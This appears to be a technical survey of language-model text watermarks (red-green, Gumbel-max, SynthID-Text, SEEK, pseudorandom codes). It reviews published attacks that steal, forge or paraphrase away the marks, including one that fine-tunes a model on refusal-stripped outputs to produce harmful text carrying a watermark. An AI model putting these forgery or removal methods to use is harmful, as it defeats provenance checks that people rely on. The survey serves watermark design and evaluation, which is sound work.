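| Red-green, width 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max, width 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max, width 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max, width 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

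The student reproduced the fixed list almost perfectly. Widening the context from one token to two barely affected a detector with the key, but it raised the student's median p-value from below one in a million to one in ten. This is probably because the key makes the lists look random. The student can't infer what is green after "quite good" from what is green after "very good", so it has to memorise each list separately. The students also learned a third family of schemes, which draws its random numbers from a long secret sequence rather than from a hash of the preceding tokens.

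Gu and colleagues use "low-distortion" loosely for settings that change the model's behaviour less, such as a smaller δ or a wider context. They did not find a number of samples at which such marks become learnable. At width 2, all 640,000 samples gave only the weak result in the table. In a separate experiment, the student learned from the watermarked model's full probabilities instead of its text, and training five times as long lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. The improvement showed no sign of levelling off, which suggests that a wide context increases the training needed to learn the mark but does not prevent learning. Outsiders rarely see those probabilities, so this experiment is better evidence of what is possible in principle than of how much effort an attacker would need.

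The attacker's model does not have to resemble the target. Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model that splits text into tokens differently, learned the width-1 mark from Llama's output nearly as well as the copy of Llama had. Pythia's median p-value was 4 × 10⁻⁶.

To test forgery, Gu and colleagues collected 52,000 responses from a chat version of Llama 2 with a mark of width 1, removed the refusals and trained Alpaca-7B, a more compliant model, on the rest. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to a set of test questions, whereas the trained Alpaca gave harmful answers to 71% of them. Those harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 at a typical length of about 600 tokens. That is suspicious, but a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would have missed more than half of them. A few months later, Jovanović and colleagues published a much more reliable attack against a stronger watermark.

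Further training can also erase the watermark a student has learned. When Gu and colleagues continued to train their students on ordinary web text, the watermark disappeared within 2,500 steps. This is a serious drawback for developers who hope to build a lasting mark into open models, since users often train such models further. But it hardly affects a forger, who can stop training once the model has learned the mark.

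An, Park and colleagues (2025) showed in *DITTO* that distillation can carry a trusted model's mark into another model. They trained a small model on about 10,000 marked outputs, extracted the bias it had picked up and applied that bias to an unmarked model. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 then attributed 51% to 97% of that model's texts to the trusted model. Researchers call this inheritance radioactivity, and it can also happen by accident. A company that trains on web text may absorb another provider's mark, although a mark diluted by plenty of ordinary text may be too faint to detect in a single document.

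### What newer tests have changed

For the simplest designs, newer tests have confirmed the results of 2023 and 2024. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) tested both the 2024 stealing method and distillation on two models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B. When the scheme used a fixed list or a context width of 1, between 57% and 100% of the forgeries passed as watermarked. The detector was lenient, with a false positive rate of 5%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those measured at one in 1,000.

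Carmona and colleagues also tried a simpler attacker, who counts words in only 200 watermarked texts. Against a width of 1, this attacker's forgeries passed 81% of the time on OPT-1.3B and 55% on Mistral-7B. To check that the attacker had learned something, they had the same program favour a random list of words, and those texts passed only 7% to 9% of the time. Against the fixed list on OPT-1.3B, however, the random-list texts passed 43% of the time, so the attacker's 97% there partly reflects a weakness of the detector rather than knowledge of the list.

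Schemes that read several preceding tokens resisted forgery far better, and forgeries of some, including SynthID-Text, passed at close to the 5% rate expected by chance. But Carmona and colleagues ran only the simple counting attack on a red-green mark of width 4. They reasoned that stronger attacks would also fail, because these had failed against two other schemes that take the key from several preceding tokens. That inference is weak because both of those schemes are designed to leave the model's word probabilities unchanged on average, whereas a red-green mark shifts them, and the 2024 method works by detecting such shifts.

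Later tests of the 2024 method found much lower success rates than the original study's figure of over 80%. When An and colleagues ran it against a red-green mark, only 4% to 28% of the forgeries passed at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of attacks on watermarks, tested it at widths 1 and 3 with 100 texts per run, and the detector accepted 0% to 1%. The strength of the mark may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues set δ to 2 and An and colleagues set it to 3, compared with 4 in the original study. The tests also used different models, thresholds and ways of judging success, and none of them isolates the cause. A provider should not treat the original figure as the general risk of forgery, because it describes one attack on one set of watermarks. The low figures are not general either, because other methods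 succeeded against the same marks.

Forgeries made with one of those methods, De-Mark, passed the detector 98% to 100% of the time in tests by Li and colleagues. The rate was 47% to 64% when the text also had to meet a quality standard. This attacker had more information than the one in the 2024 study, because De-Mark sends the model prompts designed to test particular tokens and can read the probabilities that some services disclose with their answers. The probabilities do not seem essential. An and colleagues tested a version that doesn't use them, and its forgeries still passed 70% to 90% of the time at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

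De-Mark succeeded at a context width of 3 as well as at 1. The context counts indicate how long someone who only collects text must wait for a phrase to recur, but an attacker who chooses the prompts can make the model continue the same phrase as often as necessary. Attacks may also be starting to need less text. *RLSpoofer* (2026) describes one that could forge the watermark after training on only 100 pairs of human text and watermarked paraphrase. To estimate its exposure, a provider therefore has to consider which prompts it will answer and whether it reveals token probabilities, as well as the context width.

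## Does leaving the text's distribution unchanged stop the leak?

Counting attacks on red-green watermarks work because green words appear too often. Distortion-free schemes such as Gumbel-max sampling guarantee that each word's probability stays the same, but only on average over all the keys the provider might have drawn. An attacker sees text generated with the one key the provider drew and keeps using. Whether anything leaks depends on how much text the guarantee covers.

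### One token, one text, many queries

Suppose a user asks a model to toss a coin twice, and it answers with two tokens, each "heads" or "tails" with probability 1/2. Without a watermark, the four possible answers are equally likely.

To mark the answer, the provider draws a secret number u between 0 and 1, and the system writes "heads" whenever u is no larger than the model's probability of heads, here 0.5. Over random choices of u, heads comes up exactly half the time. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, call a rule for drawing tokens distortion-free if

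Pr[output = y] = p(y) for every token y,

where p(y) is the model's own probability for y and the randomness on the left comes from the key. This is a weak promise. If the system uses the same u for both tosses, each token is still fair on its own, yet the answer is always two heads or two tails.

Two independent secret numbers, one for each position, restore the distribution of the whole text. Averaged over keys, each of the four answers now has probability 1/4, so nobody who sees a single response can tell the marked model from an unmarked one. But the numbers stay fixed, so the marked model gives the same answer every time the user repeats the question. An unmarked model would repeat its first answer on all of the next ten tries with a probability of only about one in a million.

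Reusing the same secret numbers also reveals the key. If "heads" has probability 0.5 and the answer begins with "heads", the first secret number is at most 0.5. If another prompt gives "heads" probability 0.3 and the answer begins with "tails", the number must be above 0.3. Each further response can narrow the range, and someone who knows the numbers roughly can write on any subject using tokens that agree with them.

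Gumbel-max sampling with a hash has a form of the same weakness. It computes its numbers from the preceding tokens, so the numbers recur whenever a context recurs, even within one text. Kuditipudi and colleagues clearly saw the resulting bias when they asked for a list of 20 movies. The repeated numbers also explain why the student models in the 2023 distillation study could learn a Gumbel-max mark of width 2, although the scheme counts as distortion-free.

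A guarantee that rules out this kind of leak has to cover many queries under one key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

| Pr[D(plain, plain) = 1] − Pr[D(plain, marked) = 1] | ≤ negl(λ)

The test D can query two models. One is always the plain model, and D must determine whether the other is plain or marked. D can send any prompts to both, choosing each based on earlier answers, and only the key is secret. In the coin example, the provider would need fresh numbers for every response, and the detector would have to recover them from the text alone.

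### A long key sequence runs out

Kuditipudi and colleagues approached this by making the key very long. The provider draws a secret sequence of n random numbers and shares it with the detector. Each response uses the numbers in order from a random starting place, returning to the beginning if it reaches the end. The detector is not given the starting place, so it compares the text with every stretch of the sequence and looks for the best alignment, allowing for inserted and deleted tokens.

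The alignment makes the mark hard to remove by editing. With two open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the detector reached a p-value of 0.01 or less on 35 tokens even after random edits corrupted 40% to 50% of them. Alpaca-7B, which gives more predictable answers, was harder to mark. Only about a quarter of its responses, with a median length of around 100 tokens, reached the same p-value.

However long the secret sequence is, responses eventually share parts of it. Two replies to the same prompt that start at the same place in the sequence are identical, and replies that use overlapping stretches are correlated. If the sequence has n numbers and each response has m tokens, two responses can be expected to overlap after only on the order of √(n/m) responses. With a million numbers and responses of 400 tokens, that is about 50. To keep T responses from overlapping, n has to grow faster than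 m·T². A million responses of 400 tokens would need well over 400 trillion numbers, and the detector would have to search all of them for every text it checks.

Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off but expected the price of queries to make learning the key expensive. In *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (2025), Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues later estimated the key from a few samples and used it to forge the mark, though only in a simplified two-token setting on a very small model. Storing many separate secret sequences instead of one does not help either. Christ and Gunn point out in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) that the detector has to search the whole list for each text, so the list must be fairly short, and an attacker can make enough queries to see the same sequence twice.

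### Outsiders can test for reuse

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, turned such repetition into statistical tests that need only prompts and replies. To look for a fixed key sequence, they ask a model again and again to continue "This is the story of" and count the different replies. A plain model almost never writes the same long reply twice. A model with n secret starting places can give at most n different replies, and after q queries the expected number is

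n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^q)

With a sequence of 256 numbers, 1,000 queries should therefore produce only about 251 different stories.

To test for a red-green mark, the testers ask the model to finish a sentence with a random word from a short list of fruits. They vary the opening of the sentence and, separately, a run of digits just before the gap. An unwatermarked model may prefer one fruit to another, but the digits should hardly affect its preference. With a red-green mark, the digits determine the green list, so changing them shifts the preference, and the shift is the same whatever the opening. For schemes that keep a cache of recently used contexts and switch the mark off when one recurs, a third test compares the model's choices with and without the context in the cache.

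Gloaguen and colleagues tested seven variants of these schemes on five open models and found the marks easy to detect, including those designed to preserve the model's distribution. They also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro in 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI had announced any text watermark, and found no strong evidence of one.

SynthID-Text is the more interesting case because it is widely used. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) applied the tests to their own copy of a model marked with it. The tests for key sequences and caches found nothing, but the red-green test detected the mark consistently, with a p-value near zero. The default version they tested preserves the distribution of a single response, but its tournament still favours the same tokens whenever the same preceding tokens recur, and the red-green test detects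 this pattern. Because SynthID-Text also has a cache, the test works only if the tester estimates the context width correctly. They found no reliable evidence of a mark in the Gemini 1.5 API, which agreed with Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website carried it.

Forging a mark takes much more than detecting it. Knowing which scheme and context width a provider uses can help an attacker prepare, but Jovanović and colleagues found SynthID-Text considerably harder to forge than the red-green schemes they had attacked earlier. If a presence test detects a provider's watermark, the provider should conclude that its outputs contain some usable evidence about the key, but it would need to measure separately how much effort an attacker needs to exploit that evidence.

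### Seeding the mark with the text's own surprises

Christ, Gunn and Zamir obtain fresh secret numbers for every response without storing any. Their tool is a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look like independent random numbers to anyone without the key. Its inputs must never repeat, so each response needs a unique identifier, and the detector has to be able to recover that identifier from the text. They use the beginning of the response itself:

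1. The system writes the opening with ordinary randomness and no watermark.
2. After each choice it adds −log₂ p to a running total, where p is the probability the model gave to what it wrote. A choice with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a certain one adds nothing.
3. When the total reaches λ bits, the text so far becomes the seed r.
4. From then on, the system computes each secret number from the key, the seed and the position, and uses it to make the next choice as in the coin example.

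The paper's scheme works on bits rather than tokens. For GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token becomes a string of about 17 bits, and the system chooses one bit at a time.

The proof depends on the running total, which Christ and colleagues call empirical entropy. The chance that a new response produces the same seed as a particular earlier one is at most 2^−λ. With λ = 128 and a billion earlier responses, the chance of matching any of them is about 3 in 10³⁰. An attacker cannot force a match through prompting. If a prompt makes the model recite a set phrase, the phrase adds almost nothing to the total, so no seed forms and the system writes no mark. A fixed context width lacks this safeguard, because three tokens such as "one of the" may contain hardly any surprise.

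To check a text, the detector tries every possible opening as the seed, computes the numbers that would follow, and measures how well the rest of the text agrees with them. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Undetectability has limits that no design can avoid. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key, so the guarantee holds only against efficient attackers. Predictable text must also stay unmarked. If a response contains only t bits of empirical entropy, an attacker can detect any mark with a number of queries exponential in t, because there are so few likely responses. Christ and colleagues prove, for the same reason, that a user can strip any undetectable mark by requesting the response one token at a time, since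 a single token is too predictable to carry it. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token response obtained this way would have cost about $960 instead of 48 cents.

### Codes that survive editing

This mark is fragile because changing one word in the opening changes the seed, and all the text that depended on it then looks unmarked. Christ and colleagues also describe a version in which each stretch of text seeds the next, so the detector needs only an intact excerpt with enough entropy. Edits scattered through the whole text still destroy the mark.

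Christ and Gunn solved this with pseudorandom error-correcting codes. An ordinary error-correcting code gives a string enough structure that a receiver can recognise it even after some of its bits have changed. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the decoding key can detect that structure. To everyone else, any number of codewords look like random bits. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) restates the definition for codewords made of symbols from any vocabulary, but Christ and Gunn's constructions use bits.

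For each response, the system draws a new codeword and uses its bits in place of coin tosses. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 at that position, the system writes 1 with probability 60%, and if the codeword has a 0, it writes 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so the overall chance of a 1 is still 30%. The text copies the codeword exactly where the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, but the codeword has almost no effect where one value is nearly certain. This makes the text a noisy copy of the codeword. Later edits add more noise, and the decoder corrects both kinds.

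The decoding key is a list of parity checks. Leaving aside a random mask and some deliberate noise, each check names a few positions in the codeword at which the number of ones is even. Unrelated text passes about half of the checks, and a damaged codeword passes slightly more. If a share q of the bits is wrong and each check covers t positions, a check succeeds with probability

(1 + (1 − 2q)^t) / 2

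With a quarter of the bits wrong, a check of four positions holds 53.1% of the time and a check of ten holds 50.05% of the time. This makes t, the number of positions per check, hard to choose at practical sizes. With four positions, the detector needs about 4,100 checks to score a damaged codeword four standard deviations above chance. But a codeword of 5,000 bits has only about 26 trillion sets of four positions, and an attacker with a great deal of computing power could try them all. Checks of ten positions are much harder to find, but the detector would need about 17 million of them for the same confidence. The codeword in this construction has more bits than there are checks, so it would have to be longer than 17 million bits. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments. Christ and Gunn's proof avoids the difficulty by letting t grow slowly with the length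 of the codeword. This gives security for sufficiently long codewords, but the proof doesn't specify how long they must be.

Security depends on the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of distinguishing the slightly corrupted output of a random system of linear equations from random bits. Christ and Gunn must assume either that LPN is hard even for attackers whose running time grows like 2^O(√n), where n is the size of the problem, or that LPN and a second problem, planted XOR, are both hard for ordinary efficient attackers. Planted XOR is the problem of finding a sparse parity check hidden in otherwise random data. Its hardness is less established. A reviewer showed that the planted XOR assumption in Christ and Gunn's first draft was false for the parameters they had chosen, so they had to change them.

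Under either assumption, the mark in a text with enough entropy survives random substitutions at any constant rate below 50%. It also survives random deletions at any constant rate below 100%, provided the text isn't too repetitive.

People who edit a text have usually seen other outputs, which may guide their changes. The original proofs assumed that errors were independent of the key, but edits guided by earlier outputs can depend on the key because those outputs do. The same problem arises within a single long response, which contains several codewords, because the errors in one can depend on the earlier codewords. Christ and Gunn overlooked this in their first version, and a random mask on each codeword fixed it.

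Cohen and colleagues proved that the seeded scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir stays detectable even when users base their edits on many earlier answers, and conjectured the same for the pseudorandom codes. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture for Christ and Gunn's codes. They also built "ideal" codes, again assuming that LPN resists attackers that run for time 2^O(√n). For providers that publish the encoding key, they built a code whose security property is modelled on that of encryption that stays secure even when an attacker can have other messages decrypted. That proof uses the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as truly random.

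### An undetectable mark can still be forged

An undetectable watermark may still be forgeable, even though attackers cannot perceive the pattern they would have to imitate. The natural way to prove otherwise is to turn a successful forger into a test D that tells the marked model from the plain one, which would contradict undetectability. D would run the forger against the unknown model and answer "marked" if the forgery worked. This proof fails because checking the forgery requires the key, which D does not have. Even if forgeries made after querying the marked model always passed the detector and those made after querying the plain model never did, only the owner of the key could see the difference.

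Some undetectable watermarks are easy to forge. Christ and Gunn's codes have a public-key version in which anyone can make codewords and only decoding requires a secret. The codewords look random even to people who hold the encoding key. If a provider published that key, its watermark would remain undetectable, but anyone could draw codewords, feed them to an open model and produce marked text about anything. A provider trying to prevent forgery would have no reason to publish the key, but the example shows that a proof of undetectability cannot by itself rule out forgery.

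Undetectability defeats every attack that relies on seeing a bias. If counting words revealed which ones the key favours, the count would also distinguish marked text from unmarked text, which undetectability rules out. For the same reason, a student model trained on the marked text cannot learn a bias that outsiders could measure. The definition does not rule out the student's text passing the secret detector, so a claim about forgery needs an argument about the particular scheme. In the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, a forger who starts from a new opening would have to predict the pseudorandom function on an input they have never seen, which is infeasible if the function is good. With pseudorandom codes, as Lin and colleagues explained, a text can be close to a hidden codeword and still be unlike everything the model wrote.

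An attacker can still misuse genuine passages in all of these schemes. A detector that recognises excerpts will flag any document that contains a long enough marked passage, including a hateful pamphlet into which someone has pasted a page of the model's harmless advice. The excerpt detector that Christ, Gunn and Zamir describe returns only yes or no for the whole text, not which part carried the mark. As with any mark that tolerates editing, an attacker can also make a harmless answer offensive by changing a few words. For attribution, Christ and Gunn therefore add a second, deliberately fragile procedure that checks for a digital signature hidden in the text and returns only the portion that the model wrote word for word.

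### The price of the strong guarantee

Christ, Gunn and Zamir published proofs but no experiments, and the constants in their scheme are large. With λ = 128 and 17 bits per token, a typical text shorter than about 2,000 tokens cannot reach the detector's threshold even if every bit is a fair coin toss, and real prose is much more predictable. They did not try to optimise the constants, and they list lowering the entropy requirement as an open problem. Detection also takes a lot of computation in the version that recognises excerpts. The detector tries every combination of seed and passage, more than 50 billion for a 400-token text, whereas a red-green detector makes one pass over the text.

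No large provider has announced a text watermark with the many-query guarantee. How well the marks now in use resist forgery depends on how slowly their keys leak.

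## Which design changes make a statistical watermark harder to learn?

A provider can slow an attacker's learning by changing how the watermark uses its key. The simplest change is to widen the context, so that the watermark's preference at each step depends on several preceding tokens instead of one. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tried this in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the same year they proposed the red-green scheme, to keep outsiders from learning the green lists. A wider context gives a forger many more lists to learn.

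### The cost of a wider context

A wider context also makes the mark easier to remove. The detector computes each token's colour from the token and its context, so replacing one token disturbs its own score and that of every later token whose context included it. At width 1, replacing "late" in "the train was late again on Monday morning" disturbs two scores, those of the new word and of "again". At width 4, it disturbs five, because "late" was also in the context for "on", "Monday" and "morning". A disturbed token may still be green by chance, but on average it contributes no evidence.

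When edits are scattered at random, a score survives only if the token and its whole context escape. If the editor replaces a share r of the tokens and the context width is h, the share of scores that survive is

(1 − r)^(h+1)

In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, chance alone would give 50 green tokens. If 120 are green, z is about 11.4 at either width 1 or width 4. If an editor then replaces 30% of the tokens, 49% of the scores survive at width 1, and z falls to about 5.6, which is still above the usual threshold of 4. At width 4, only 17% survive, and z falls to about 1.9.

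Real paraphrasers also reorder and shorten sentences, but they tend to leave some phrases intact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore expected paraphrasing to dilute the mark rather than erase it, so that the detector needs more text. If a token's chance of being green is still a fraction ε above normal after the rewriting, the detector needs about

z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens to reach a score of z. With γ = 0.25 and z = 4, that is 300 tokens when ε is 0.4 and 1,200 when it is 0.2, so halving the remaining excess quadruples the text required. In their human trial, volunteers rewrote marked answers with the explicit aim of removing the mark. The detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

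*AutoMark* (2026), which used automated research to search for better watermarks, points out that very narrow contexts repeat often, which makes a model's texts resemble each other. Repeats also aren't independent evidence, so the detector has to count each combination of context and token only once. At widths 0 and 1, a text contains fewer distinct combinations, which makes the mark harder to detect and can cancel some of the gain in robustness.

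A provider that widens the context gains little by keeping the width secret. Gloaguen and colleagues correctly estimated the width for red-green marks on three open models with about 5,000 extra queries each. SelfHash required 50,000 queries.

### Self-hashing

The effect of an edit depends on both the number of tokens in the context and how the scheme combines them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared three methods. The first adds the tokens together before hashing, so changing any of them changes the green list. The second uses only the token h places back, so most substitutions leave the list unchanged, but it has no more lists than a scheme with a context of one token. The third hashes each token separately and keeps the smallest value, so the list changes only when that value does.

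SelfHash uses the smallest value and also includes the candidate token, the one whose colour the system is about to determine. In the notation of Jovanović and colleagues, the seed is

min{H(T_{t−3}), H(T_{t−2}), H(T_{t−1}), H(T_t)} · ξ · H(T_t)

where T_t is the candidate, the other three are the tokens before it, H gives a token's hash value and ξ is the key. Generation is slower because the system cannot draw up one green list for the position. It has to take the likely candidates one at a time and compute the colour that each would have.

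Taking the minimum makes the mark much less fragile. A substitution changes the smallest of four hash values only if the old or new token has the smallest value. If hash values behave like random numbers, this happens two times in five. One substitution therefore disturbs the replaced token's own score and, on average, 1.2 of the next three, for a total of 2.2. That is barely more than the two scores it disturbs at width 1, whereas it disturbs four in a scheme that sums the three preceding tokens.

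The 2024 stealing study showed that the minimum also helps the forger, although the scheme had seemed to combine the durability of a narrow context with the secrecy of a wide one.

The same study also disputed the supposed trade-off between resisting forgery and surviving paraphrasing. An attacker needs only one table of probable green tokens for both attacks, adding its scores to a model's logits to forge the mark and subtracting them from a paraphraser's logits to remove it.

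A narrow context therefore protects against removal only until someone studies the mark. A wide context still makes the mark easier for an ordinary paraphraser to destroy.

### How SynthID-Text chooses a token

SynthID-Text combines a wide context with a different way of favouring tokens. In the version tested in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the system hashes the four preceding tokens with the key to get a seed. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.

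Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and the model chooses among three continuations. The table shows their probabilities and their scores over three rounds under one seed.

| Token | Model's probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 16.7% |
| full | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.8% |
| slow | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76.5% |

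The system draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed. Say it draws "late" four times and the other two words twice each. One possible tournament is:

1. In round 1, "full" beats "late", "slow" beats "late", "late" meets another "late", and "full" beats "slow" on a coin toss because both score 1.
2. In round 2, "slow" beats "full", and "late" beats "full".
3. In the final, "slow" beats "late", and the system writes "slow".

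The last column of the table can be calculated from G, the total probability of the tokens that score 1 in a round. The round multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − G and of every other token by 1 − G. This seed raises the probability of "slow", but others raise that of "late" or "full". Each score is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the gains and losses cancel over all seeds, and "slow" keeps its 25%. The cancellation requires exactly two candidates per match. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more candidates, which gives a stronger mark but distorts the model's probabilities.

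The detector recomputes the scores of each token in the text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unrelated text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds because more rounds give more evidence per token. Later rounds add less, though, as the tournament uses up the entropy. A literal tournament of 30 rounds would need over a billion candidates, but a program can calculate the final probabilities directly.

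The third part of SynthID-Text switches the mark off by drawing the next token without a tournament when the same four tokens have already served as a context in the current response. This protects text quality, because reusing a seed can cause repetitive loops. By default, the system stores contexts only until the response ends, so a common phrase still produces the same scores in every new response. Storing them longer would extend the guarantee of unchanged probabilities to several responses, but it would make the mark harder to detect and require more computation during generation.

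*AutoMark* explores alternatives that keep the mark on. Its Ladder method counts how often each recent run of tokens has occurred in the response, picks the shortest run whose count is below a limit, and hashes that run together with its length and count. A repeated phrase then gets a new seed. But its first appearance in each response would still get the same seed, so a forger could keep gathering evidence about it across responses.

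### Forging and removing SynthID-Text's mark

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that generative watermarks are vulnerable to learning, forgery and removal, but did not measure how easily someone could forge theirs. In December 2024, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured this on their own copy of SynthID-Text, using their existing counting attack unchanged. They watermarked the output of Llama-2-7B and collected 30,000 responses of 800 tokens. They generated forgeries from creative writing prompts and judged them by the same standard as in their earlier study, again with a false positive rate of one in 1,000. They added SynthID-Text's parts one at a time to see how much each contributed.

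| Watermark | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|
| Earlier red-green schemes | over 80% |
| Red-green scheme with context width 4 | 15% |
| The same with tournament sampling | 9% |
| The same with the mark off in repeated contexts (full SynthID-Text) | 4% |
| Full SynthID-Text, with 90,000 responses collected | 15% |

The wider context accounts for most of the drop in the table, but the order in which the researchers added the parts makes the wider context look more important than it is. When they added the tournament directly to a scheme of width 3, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 30%. They suspect that the tournament weakens their attack because the attack is designed for a watermark that favours all green tokens equally. In a tournament, the boost depends on the scores in every round and on the model's probabilities for the competing tokens. If they are right, an attack designed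 for unequal boosts might succeed more often. Switching the mark off in repeated contexts helps because the collected text then contains less of the signal.

Tripling the number of responses cancelled the combined effect of the tournament and the switching-off. At the January 2024 prices used in the stealing study, 90,000 responses would cost about $126, so getting the extra text is not a major obstacle unless the provider limits queries. Using a Bayesian detector lowered the attack's success rate to 5% again. Jovanović and colleagues left open what an attacker with ten times as much text could do.

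A 15% success rate is low for an attacker who needs one particular text to pass, but less so for one who can circulate several. If attempts succeed independently, there is an 80% chance that at least one of ten forgeries passes. Even at a 4% success rate, the chance is about one in three.

The mark became much easier to remove. DIPPER, an ordinary paraphrasing model, removed it from texts of about 1,000 tokens in more than 90% of attempts without any information about the watermark. Using the learned table raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Widening the context to four tokens caused most of the loss in durability.

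Newer tests confirm that SynthID-Text's mark rarely survives rewriting, although the gap between it and red-green marks looks smaller. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite passages generated by two open models. The mark disappeared from 178 of the 192 passages in which the detector had found it, and 170 of the rewrites also met a quality standard. Across three models, this kind of rewriting removed SynthID-Text's mark 81% to 97% of the time and a red-green mark 67% to 88% of the time. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed SynthID-Text's mark from 58 of 59 texts and two red-green marks from every text in which they had been detectable. Before paraphrasing, that setup detected SynthID-Text's mark in only about 20% of marked texts, so the result may reflect a weak configuration more than the design.

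Evidence on forgery is more mixed. Carmona and colleagues had almost no success forging SynthID-Text, but An and colleagues did far better with distillation, which Carmona's team had not tried. In An's tests with two target models, a detector with a nominal false positive rate of one in 1,000 flagged 80% and 87% of the forged creative writing texts as watermarked. It flagged 96% and 94% of genuine SynthID-Text output.

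The same method failed on book reports, where only 8% and 1% of the forgeries passed. This may be because a forger with a context of four tokens depends heavily on phrases that occur in the training text, and the creative writing may have reused more of them. The detector also flagged 2% and 10% of unmarked creative writing from the forger models, which is above its nominal false-positive rate but can't explain success rates of 80% or more. The experiment used only open models from the Llama family and did not require the forgeries to meet a quality standard, so it is weak evidence about Gemini or Claude. Still, it shows that SynthID-Text's good result against the counting attack does not extend to every way of learning the mark.

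### Letting several tokens support the same rule

SynthID-Text is less durable in exchange for more secrecy. In *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) sought both in a red-green scheme. They started from the smallest-hash method and gave the hash function very few possible values. Several tokens in the context then often share the smallest value, and an editor has to replace all of them to change the green list. With a context of eight tokens and 16 hash values, the detector found the mark in 79% of texts after ChatGPT had rewritten them, compared with 50% for the ordinary version. But 16 hash values allow only 16 green lists, and the text became noticeably less varied.

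Their final scheme, SEEK, avoids this by dividing the vocabulary into groups and choosing the green tokens in each group separately. In the default version, there are six groups, and a hash function gives every token a number from 1 to 6. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It looks up the numbers of the six preceding tokens, for example 2, 5, 2, 1, 5 and 3.
2. For groups 1, 2, 3 and 5, whose numbers appear, it uses the key and the group's number to choose the green tokens.
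3. For groups 4 and 6, whose numbers do not appear, it uses a default choice, which also depends on the key.
4. It combines the green tokens of all six groups into one list and adds δ to their logits.

If an editor replaces the first of these six tokens, the context still contains another 2, so the green tokens in group 2 stay the same. Replacing the only 1 would change the green tokens in group 1 but would not affect a next token from another group. If the numbers are random, one substitution disturbs about 1.7 scores on average, including that of the replaced token, compared with seven for a scheme that hashes six preceding tokens together. SEEK also has up to 2⁶, or 64, different green lists, whereas the smallest-hash method with six values has only six.

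Shen and colleagues tested forgery using the counting attack from the 2024 study, again with 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens. The table shows how many creative writing forgeries passed a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000. The last column shows how often a detector with a false positive rate of one in 100 still found the mark in news-style texts after ChatGPT had rewritten them.

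| Scheme | Forgeries that passed | Mark still detected after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Basic red-green, width 1 | 83% | 73% |
| Sum, width 4 | 17% | 14% |
| SelfHash, width 4 | 85% | 74% |
| SelfHash, width 6 | 13% | 53% |
| SEEK, width 6 | 10% | 81% |

SelfHash at width 6 is a fairer baseline for SEEK than the width 4 version Shen and colleagues use in their summary, which makes the reduction in forgery look dramatic. Increasing the width from 4 to 6 had already cut successful forgeries from 85% to 13%, and SEEK lowered this only to 10%. The difference was larger for fake news, where the rate fell from 31% to 18%. Against distillation, with the detector's false positive rate set to one in 100, SEEK cut forgeries from 24% to 11% for creative writing but only from 17% to 16% for fake news.

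SEEK's main advantage is that its mark survives rewriting even with a wide context. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote news-style texts, the detection rate was 70% for SEEK and 28% for SelfHash at width 6. A more aggressive DIPPER setting still hid SEEK's mark in roughly half to two thirds of texts. According to the preprint, SEEK "breaks" the trade-off, but Shen and colleagues wrote more modestly in their NeurIPS abstract that it "expands the trade-off boundary".

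The two attacks that Shen and colleagues used predate SEEK and do not exploit its structure, so a forger who exploits it might do better than these tests suggest. A token's colour depends only on whether its group's number appears somewhere in the context. That makes two cases per token, or 64,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, compared with about a billion combinations of context and token at width 1. The hash function that assigns the numbers does not use the key, so by Kerckhoffs' principle a designer should assume that an attacker knows it. Such an attacker would not have to wait for particular phrases to recur.

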